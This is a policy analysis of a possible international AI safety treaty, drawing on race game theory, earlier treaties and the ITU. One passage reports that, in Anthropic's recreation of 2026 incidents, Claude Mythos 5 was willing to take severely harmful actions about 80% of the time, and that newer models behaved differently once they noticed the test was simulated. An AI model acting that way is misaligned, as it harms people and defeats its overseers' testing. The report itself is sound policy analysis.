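With the original payoffs, racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise doesn't solve it, because a country that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

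If a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on any country that races, racing yields 2 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one, so restraint is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. If they catch only some, the expected penalty is 2 multiplied by the chance of detection, so they need to catch more than half to keep it above 1.

Penalties may be unnecessary if racing endangers the racer too. Suppose a country that races alone creates a risk of catastrophe for both sides, lowering its own payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better to race if its rival races (2 rather than 1). Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone, but mutual racing is also stable.

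The outcome then depends on whether each side trusts the other. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when p exceeds two thirds. A treaty that let each side see what the other was doing could raise p above that level, so assurance might be enough without penalties.

A catastrophe would also hurt a country that showed restraint while its rival raced, and it would hurt both countries if both raced. Subtracting 1.5 from those payoffs as well leaves the two-thirds figure unchanged, because when the rival races, a country loses the same 1.5 whether it races or shows restraint. But mutual racing is then worth only 0.5 to each country, so both have more to gain from an agreement.

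*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a general condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, F is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first, S is the payoff to the other, c is the cost that accelerated development imposes on both, and x is the chance that a cautious country wins against one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(F − S) is greater than c. With F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side equals 2, so a shared cost above 2 makes mutual caution stable.

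Other researchers reach similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but will race if it expects the other to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that AGI would give one country a decisive lead. Starting from payoffs close to those above, they therefore lower the lone racer's from 4 to 3, which makes racing alone worth no more than mutual restraint.

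Roussel and colleagues model how bad a catastrophe would have to be for countries to pause rather than race to build superintelligence. They assume that a winner that raced faces a 15% risk of catastrophe and a winner that paused faces none. Take two evenly matched countries that expect the winner to take everything and have little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above that, each pauses regardless. If the assumed risk is 5% instead of 15%, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute.

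The model gives both countries the same payoffs, but a country that is behind may race for a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader, even when the leader would rather pause. The model also assumes that governments agree about the danger, which they don't. It leaves out elections, rival companies, repeated decisions over many years, and the option of a limited pause by one side. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The inputs are illustrative, but the result suggests that a leader could pause briefly without a treaty and stay ahead.

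The model's main limitation is that it includes only two countries. It explains why the United States and China might want an agreement with each other, but not why 190 other states would join.

### States without frontier companies gain a say

One argument for a treaty is about fairness. A few companies and the governments that host them decide how much risk everyone runs, and people who bear a risk should have a say in it. A treaty conference in which every party has a vote would give them that say. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that those few hold the brakes, and that the UN can keep other countries from becoming "simply the track that the AI race is run on".

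However, a vote cannot bind a state that stays out of the treaty, and the United States and China could stay out. They could also join on terms that give them control, as in one version of MIRI's draft treaty. The other states have some bargaining power if they act together, mainly because AI companies want to sell to their customers. These states are more likely to win a right to incident reports and test results than a power to halt a training run in California, but that right would still be an improvement on what they have now.

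### Is the science ready for fixed rules?

Several objections apply to any binding treaty, whoever hosts it. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil, 2023), a Washington think tank's paper for the UN, argues that states can act together only against a risk they can define. Governments broadly agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, but researchers still dispute the long-run risks of advanced AI. Governments will therefore struggle to agree on which risks to tackle first, or how.

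The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument because they make one kind of risk much more concrete than it was in 2023. But they also show how immature the testing is. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it could not find a single cause afterwards. When it recreated part of the scenario, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A treaty written in 2025 that required developers to test their models before release might well have allowed the release of Claude Mythos 5.

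*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* answers the objection with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious harm. The principle gives governments a reason to act but doesn't tell them what to do. A better reply is that some duties don't require settled science. Developers can isolate dangerous tests, report accidents and admit outside investigators without knowing why models misbehave. But they cannot certify that a model is safe, and nobody can say with confidence where to set a compute cap. Nabil's objection is therefore strong against detailed technical limits and much weaker against basic duties such as reporting accidents.

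### Weak texts and outdated thresholds

Nabil also expects a body with a very broad mandate to struggle with its members' competing priorities and political values. Since a treaty binds only states that consent, negotiators who want every state to join must accept what the most reluctant government will sign. The resulting treaty may be too weak to change anything, and governments may then treat the problem as solved. Nabil points to the UN's difficulties over autonomous weapons, a much better defined subject than AI safety as a whole.

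Negotiators can avoid this by going ahead without the reluctant states. In most fields a stronger text would justify their absence, but in AI the reluctant states may be the ones with the frontier companies. Supporters can also accept a weak treaty and hope to strengthen it later through protocols. Earlier treaties offer some evidence of whether that works.

A treaty with strong, precise limits could become outdated, because parties may take years to ratify an amendment. Until they do, its thresholds could cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

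Gan describes a related problem that arises even if everyone respects the limit. Suppose two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A country that later cheats in secret will have more computing power, so it will move ahead faster and leave its rival less time to respond. Gan measures the time left to answer a breach by how long the weaker country would need to catch up with a paused leader. In his example, this falls from twelve months to less than six after two years, and the agreement remains worth keeping for about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost thirty-two months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. But an AI Futures Project plan that he discusses would have the United States and China pause for five years, far longer than any of these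 periods.

The usual remedy is to put the numerical limits in an annex that a technical body can revise without a new ratification. That would keep the limits up to date, but parliaments would be agreeing in advance to limits they had not seen, and the technical body would gain considerable power.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and concentrated power

In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. That access would reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets to rivals, so states will refuse it even when both sides would gain from restraint. They argue that nuclear inspection was easier to accept because a visit to a power station shows little about a country's conventional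 forces.

Their argument is most convincing for limits on how armies use AI. A treaty that counted chips or checked for large training runs might require much less access, depending on technical methods still in development. There is also a small precedent for closer access. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to METR. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but the investigators said that no undisclosed removals were important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI had invited the researchers, and a company or an army would be far less willing to admit inspectors whom a rival government had helped choose.

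The sovereignty objection is that national governments should make decisions about a technology this important, because citizens can vote out a national government but not an international agency. US officials take this position most bluntly. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the United States rejects any attempt to build a global system to control superintelligence and that countries should make their own rules. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes President Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is".

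A treaty need not override a state's sovereignty, because states choose whether to join and can usually leave. A country whose computers are attacked by a foreign company's model has also lost some control over its own affairs. The sovereignty objection is still fair against particular designs, such as a council that can tighten the treaty's limits without the consent of every party.

A stronger version of the objection concerns abuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include among the catastrophic risks of AGI the possibility that a group controlling a well-behaved system could use it to dominate everyone else. They don't direct this against treaties, but it applies to any treaty that would gather the most powerful systems in one place. The joint laboratory proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would do so, and whoever captured it would control systems that no one outside could match.

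Supporters can answer that a few companies and governments already hold this power, with less supervision. They can also propose separating the functions, so that the inspectors own no models and the people who set the limits don't enforce them. An agency that only inspects would be much less tempting to capture than a laboratory. The danger of abuse is therefore mainly a reason to prefer a modest treaty to an ambitious one.

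### Would controls hold back poorer states?

Limits on chips, training or the release of models could stop countries that came late to AI from catching up. Stokel-Walker notes that some countries benefit more than others from faster AI development. US officials make a broader case against restriction. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

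Of the published proposals, MIRI's compute cap would most disadvantage countries that don't already have large models. Companies could keep running the large models they had already trained, while a country without one could not train its own. A light framework convention would have little of this effect, since most poorer states have no developer near the frontier for it to restrain.

States could also write access to the technology into the treaty, which might make restraint easier to sustain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched rivals need less fear of a catastrophe to keep to a mutual pause if the loser of the race still shares in the benefits. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the level of fear at which the pause becomes stable drops from about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory to about 0.8 times. But a model capable enough to transform a poor country's economy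 may also help someone build a weapon. Supervised access to hosted services would be safer than handing over the model itself, but would leave the recipients dependent on the supplier.

### Objections to the UN in particular

Other critics doubt the UN more than they doubt treaties. The UN works more slowly than AI companies, and its members want different things from AI. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that persuading the United States to invest political capital in the UN is "an extremely uphill task". Nabil would rather add AI work to existing UN bodies than create a single agency, arguing that one agency could not handle weapons, human rights and economic development well because each requires different expertise.

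States could still negotiate a treaty outside the UN and open it to everyone later, or limit a UN treaty to a narrow subject. The UN's advantage is its membership. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so moving the talks out of the UN to please the United States could make it harder to bring in China.

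### Would national law, soft law or a small club work faster?

Schüür prefers national rules partly because a government can adopt them without waiting for other countries. Aguirre wants countries to immediately require licences before development and before release, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work. Such laws are compatible with a treaty, which would have to work through national law anyway. But they don't end the race between countries, because each government is still unsure what its rivals are doing.

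Soft law is also quick, and Nabil recommends voluntary principles like those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Such principles would not restrain a race if racing is the dominant strategy, but they could help the two sides coordinate if both fear a shared catastrophe and each can see that the other is keeping its word.

The most serious alternative to a universal treaty is an agreement among a small group. Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would agree on common standards for military AI. They think companies might join voluntarily to keep access to profitable markets and government resources. Helberg favours partnerships among free-market economies. The coalition led by Finland and Norway could also be the core of such a group. Hallas (2026) writes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the coalition's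 call echoes a proposal by Anthropic for a global AI body. Small groups also have theoretical support, since Roussel and colleagues expect that adding countries to their model would make a pause harder to sustain.

Which states join a treaty matters more than how many. Because computing power is so concentrated, a pact between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier training and directly address the race between them. A group of free-market economies without China would leave out the main rival, and the Finnish-Norwegian coalition currently includes neither power. But a US-China pact would give other states no vote and no right to information. It would also leave developers free to move to third countries, a problem that would be small at first but grow as computing power spread.

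The two approaches can be used in sequence. The states with the most computing power could first agree on limits and inspection, then offer other states access to technology and a share in decisions if they accept the same duties. This order is risky for the states that join later, because they would have no part in writing the original rules. They would have the most influence before the first agreement was final, while the founders still needed access to their markets and their promise not to shelter developers who wanted to leave the founding states.

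## What does the record of earlier treaties show?

Researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and outside trade and finance the results are mostly disappointing. The broadest evidence comes from "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a 2022 review in the journal PNAS by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They pooled existing studies using the methods medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. Some treaties have done much better than the average, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

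### What the average treaty achieves

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the statistical analysis, and the team analysed 53 treaties, Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. A published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the planned comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of parties. Publishing a plan first makes it harder to search the data for a striking result.

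*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. For example, child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

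The finding that matters most for AI is that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that coincided with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for a modest AI treaty built around incident reports and shared test results, which is probably the easiest kind for governments to accept. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies also had no measurable effect, and results tended to be worse when more countries took part in the negotiations. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those among hundreds.

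Trade treaties worked with or without formal sanctions, probably because members can punish a country that cheats by restricting its access to their markets, without needing a court. Members of a climate treaty can't withhold a stable climate from a country that keeps polluting. Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI treaty could copy the trade model by making market access depend on compliance.

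Some of the review's weaknesses make UN treaties look worse than they are. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high score can come from a large effect or from a lot of data, so it doesn't show how much good a treaty did. Researchers also often estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, but few non-members remain once almost every state has joined. If a treaty is meant to prevent rare disasters, there may also be few events to count. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties lack rigorous study.

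Selection is a further difficulty, because states choose which treaties to join. If the most willing states ratify first, a treaty can look effective without changing what they do. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them. Their article predates the review and is only an indirect reply to it. Selection also affects the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply. Adding a sanctions clause to an AI treaty would then achieve less than the average suggests.

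### Five regimes compared

Individual treaties also differ widely from the average. The table compares five regimes for cross-border dangers. Each regime's first date is when governments agreed to negotiate or set up a working group, except for biological weapons, where it is the date of the first British draft.

| Regime | Start to entry into force | Participation | Verification | Penalties | Result |
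|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1965–1970, just over 4 years | 190 states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | International inspectors | None in the treaty; referral to the UN Security Council | Nine nuclear-armed states, up from five declared ones in 1968 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–1975, just under 6 years | 189 states | None | Complaint to the Security Council | A huge secret Soviet programme |
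| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1997, 17 years | 193 states; Egypt, Israel and North Korea are outside | Declarations and inspections | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; some states cheated |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Convention 1981–1988, 7 years; protocol 1985–1989, just under 4 | 198 parties | National reports, with independent air measurements | Trade bans; possible loss of treaty rights | About 99% of the controlled chemicals phased out |
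| Climate convention, Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Convention 1990–1994, just over 3 years; Kyoto 1995–2005, almost 10; Paris 2011–2016, almost 5 | Convention almost universal; the United States never ratified Kyoto and has left Paris twice | National reports and expert reviews | Kyoto: a tougher later target; Paris: none | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions more than 60% above 1990 |

The number of countries that join a treaty is a poor guide to whether it works. The biological and nuclear treaties have almost the same number of parties, but the biological one has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then violated it on a vast scale, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI negotiators who leave verification for later also risk failing to agree on it.

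Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention included inspections from the start, which partly explains why the talks took so long. Parties declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspection worked less well against states that lied. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The other parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. The convention also allows challenge inspections, but no party had ever used them, according to a 2021 source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The threat of such inspections may have deterred some cheating, but MIRI's draft AI treaty would rely on them even though states have been reluctant to use them.

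Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than people expected before the NPT. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb. It is also weak against a determined state. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), but that did not stop the tests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, found that many international bodies lack direct enforcement powers and may have to rely on other institutions.

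The ozone regime is the best precedent for Singapore's idea of a framework convention. The Vienna Convention set no limits on emissions, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had replaced this target with an almost complete phase-out by 1996. They also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. In 2018 scientists measuring the air noticed that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040.

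Climate negotiators used the same two-step structure with much worse results, so the structure alone cannot explain the ozone regime's success. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall later, plus an extra 30%. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave, before the penalty could apply. The Paris Agreement replaced imposed targets with national plans, but by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted the plan due that February, according to Finke. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the second US withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026. Emissions might have risen faster without the treaties, but they have not yet fallen overall as governments wanted.

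### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest precedent involving AI is the talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons agreed to these talks in November 2013 and held the first meeting in May 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can block the other 127.

Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for "killer robots". Nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said this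 meant they had decided to start drafting an international instrument. But an instrument can be a declaration or a treaty, and the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to talk "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Drafting a text is progress after so many years of discussion, but the countries that wanted a treaty still have no promise of one.

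Governments can avoid a veto by negotiating in another forum. Canada and its allies did this for anti-personnel landmines. They launched the process in October 1996, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons, according to Finke. A majority of the General Assembly could start talks on AI safety without American consent, but the resulting treaty might cover little of the world's frontier training. Civilian safety rules should be easier to agree on than limits on weapons, though several of the same states would be among the most reluctant.

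### How closely does AI resemble what these treaties control?

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, expensive plants can make. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can produce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that with preparation, verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control.

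But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than nuclear material, and counting them doesn't show whether a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that trained experts check against objective standards. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a limit on large training runs much better than a rule that models must be safe.

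The comparison is weaker still because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them almost for free, whereas a stolen bomb can't be used to make more bombs. In this respect, a trained model is more like a pathogen, which a small laboratory can grow from a single sample. Controls on chips could slow the creation of a dangerous model but would do much less to recover one that had leaked, so a treaty would need to require strong security at the companies that hold the weights.

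Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s. Once governments restricted them, the company could sell replacements to the same customers. A company that stops training frontier models has no equally profitable substitute. AI is closer to fossil fuels in this respect, which are valuable throughout the economy. A cap on new training would still be less disruptive than giving up oil, because people could keep using existing models.

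The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to protect civilian uses. It bans the use of chemicals as weapons but permits them in industry and medicine, and inspectors monitor the ingredients. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier work describing this control of ingredients as a strong analogy for controlling compute. The comparison suits deliberate misuse but not loss of control, where the danger comes from the system's own behaviour rather than the user's purpose.

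The politics differ too, because governments had seen at Hiroshima what they were trying to prevent. Even so, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the first American plan for international control of nuclear technology, failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to a study that Hatz discusses, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China could similarly object to an AI treaty that froze the American lead.

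### Treaty timescales and the pace of AI

The climate convention, the fastest regime in the table, took 39 months from mandate to entry into force. In a study cited by the UN's scientific panel, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 48 to 860 times longer in 39 months. The trend may not last, but it would have to slow dramatically for a draft treaty to stay current.

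A fixed compute cap would become less strict before the treaty became law. At the threefold yearly efficiency improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 35 over 39 months (3 to the power of 3.25). By the time a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP became law, it would allow a model as capable as one that needed 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the time of the first draft. Later protocols add more delay. The tobacco convention's protocol on illicit trade was adopted in 2012 and entered into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

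Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months and notes that one company built a frontier data centre in about four months. He points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to study it before setting limits. For AI, he would apply limits on training from the beginning, and a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could leave after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider building enough computing power to catch up. Governments would not have to wait for a protocol, but they would have to accept the most contentious part of the treaty first.

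Once a treaty is in force, its parties can update it much faster than they wrote it. The Montreal Protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the change normally binds every party six months after formal notice. A similar rule in an AI treaty could keep a threshold for training compute current. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify, and an AI treaty might need the same safeguard before its parties could regulate something other than training.

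States can also act on a treaty before ratification is complete. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s, and the agreement never entered into force. It still had some of the best results in the PNAS review, which linked it to lower child labour and easier migration. Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects in studies that measured treaties at signature than in studies of later legal stages, perhaps because negotiating changes how governments behave. Frontier states that signed an AI treaty could agree to report incidents and admit inspectors at once, while their parliaments debated ratification.

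## Could the ITU host the treaty?

Every treaty needs a host body to provide its secretariat and meetings, and sometimes its inspectors. Balakrishnan mentioned the ITU when he suggested that the world may need an institution to set technical standards for AI. Almost every country belongs to the ITU, which already writes AI standards and whose members regularly revise binding treaties. But those treaties are about telecommunications, and when members last tried to update one of them for the internet age, more than a third of the delegations refused to sign.

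European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said in an interview reported by Mukherjee that it now has 194 member states, one more than the UN, and over 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies as members. One of its three sectors manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, another writes technical standards, and the third helps poorer countries build networks and skills.

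The member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the budget and priorities and elects the leadership. Companies and universities can attend but cannot vote, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, is itself a non-voting member.

### Which ITU rules bind states?

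| Instrument | Subject | Legal force | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | The ITU's purposes, powers and procedures | Treaties | Plenipotentiary Conference, every four years |
| Radio Regulations | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits | Treaty | World Radiocommunication Conference, every three to four years |
| International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) | Traffic between national telecoms networks | Treaty, in two versions | A special world conference, if the Plenipotentiary Conference calls one |
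| Recommendations | Technical standards | Voluntary | Committees of states and companies |

Two thirds of the delegations entitled to vote at a Plenipotentiary Conference must approve an amendment to the ITU Constitution. An amendment to the Convention, which contains more detailed procedures, needs only a majority. Either kind of amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Members usually avoid this procedure and instead pass resolutions, which direct the ITU's work without changing its treaties. The ITU (2025) bases its AI programme on a 2022 resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference, and its standards assembly added another in 2024. Members can use resolutions to greatly extend the ITU's activities, but a resolution cannot impose a duty on an AI developer or on the state where the developer trains its models.

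The Radio Regulations are the best example of the ITU's treaty-making. Each radio conference sets a provisional agenda for the next one, which gives engineers about four years to study the options. Delegates then agree on changes, nearly always by consensus, and sign a text that takes effect about a year later. Most of the changes agreed in December 2023, for example, took effect in January 2025.

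Even on this timetable, AI rules would be hard to keep up to date. At the rate of efficiency improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a compute cap would become about 81 times less strict in the four years between conferences. States also have a selfish reason to follow radio rules, because a country that ignores them can disrupt its own services and invite interference from its neighbours, while a developer that trains a forbidden model faces no such disruption.

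Recommendations come from study groups, committees in which companies do much of the drafting. If a standard is purely technical, the ITU circulates the finished draft for four weeks and approves it without a vote unless someone raises a substantive objection. A draft with regulatory implications takes longer. The study group first decides that the text is mature, and the ITU then consults all member states. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the group consider approving the draft, and a single government can still block it at the group's meeting. According to an ITU notice, draft Q.5057 failed to win approval under this slower procedure in 2026. An AI safety standard would probably have to follow the same procedure if governments intended to regulate with it.

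### The split in Dubai

The ITRs date from 1988, when state telephone monopolies needed rules for connecting international calls and dividing the revenue. The United States still defended them in 2008, warning that removing them would cause "unnecessary uncertainty and confusion", according to a statement by Richard Hill, who wrote a history of the later negotiations. His statement is attached to the ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026). But by 2008 many operators had moved to ordinary commercial contracts, and in December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to update the rules.

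The ITU's head at the time, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the conference would work by consensus. The delegations failed to reach one, mainly because they disagreed about the internet. New articles called on states to cooperate on network security and to act against spam. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use these articles to justify inspecting and censoring what people sent, although the treaty's opening article excluded content from its scope. They also objected to a non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to play an active part in the internet's development. Late one night, the chair asked delegations for a show of support and then declared the resolution adopted.

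The next day Iran demanded a vote on a preamble clause on states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The clause appealed to countries under sanctions, and it passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States, Britain and Canada then announced that they would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed the revised treaty, including Russia, China, Brazil and many African and Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan and most of Europe.

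The 1988 and 2012 texts have coexisted since the latter took effect in 2015. Parties to the 2012 text apply it among themselves and use the 1988 text with everyone else, so telephone traffic never lacked rules. If states split over an AI treaty in the same way, they would have no older text to fall back on. If the United States again stayed out, the treaty would not cover most of the largest AI clusters.

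### Adding AI to the ITRs

One option is to add AI duties to an existing ITU treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). *Call for AI Red Lines* (Hill, 2025) proposed this in October 2025 to an expert group that had been reviewing the ITRs since 2023. A year earlier, *AI Treaty* (Hill, 2024) had presented the Council of Europe's AI convention to the same group.

Hill wanted to replace an article on the routing of traffic with one on AI. Under his text, states would have to "endeavour to ensure" that AI systems used for the international telecommunication network are transparent. People should be able to tell when AI has produced something, and developers should disclose their training data and model designs. States would have a stricter duty to "ensure" that the builders of these systems are accountable for the outputs, and that AI does not have full autonomous control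 of critical systems used for the network.

He cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines in support and said his provisions were consistent with its examples. The overlap is fairly small. His text would require disclosure of AI-generated material and some human control over networks, but it would not ban systems that copy themselves or that nobody can shut down. It would also apply only to AI used for international telecommunications. The company in the earlier example could complete its training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP without breaking any of these rules, as long as nobody used the model to run a network.

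The expert group discussed the submission on 19 January 2026. Some members supported it, arguing that AI increasingly handles routing and traffic management across borders, and wanted the group's final report to refer to it. Others replied that the subject was outside the group's mandate and that the Global Call does not mention the ITRs. The group "noted" the submission, which in diplomatic language means that it took no action.

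The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (March 2026) lists AI among about twenty topics that some members wanted the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) to cover, along with spam, taxation and satellite services. Opponents saw a "fundamental incompatibility" between an inflexible treaty and fast-moving technology. Hill's proposed AI provisions appear only in an annex, as his own statement.

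Members disagreed about whether anyone uses the current rules. Some had surveyed operators in their region and found no examples, while a survey elsewhere found that operators cite the rules in their contracts. The group listed four options, from suspending the discussion to calling a new treaty conference, but did not reach consensus on any of them.

A regional group of mostly former Soviet states wants a conference to revise the treaty. It argues that the rich countries blocking a revision have their own technology agreements, which are closed to others, and that their lack of interest should not stop the majority from updating the treaty. It suggested that the country hosting the ITU's standards assembly in 2028 could also host the treaty conference. The complaint about closed agreements is fair, and many developing countries may share it. But the majority already tried updating the treaty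 without the opposing countries in 2012, and on AI those countries include the United States, which has most of the frontier companies.

### What Doha decided

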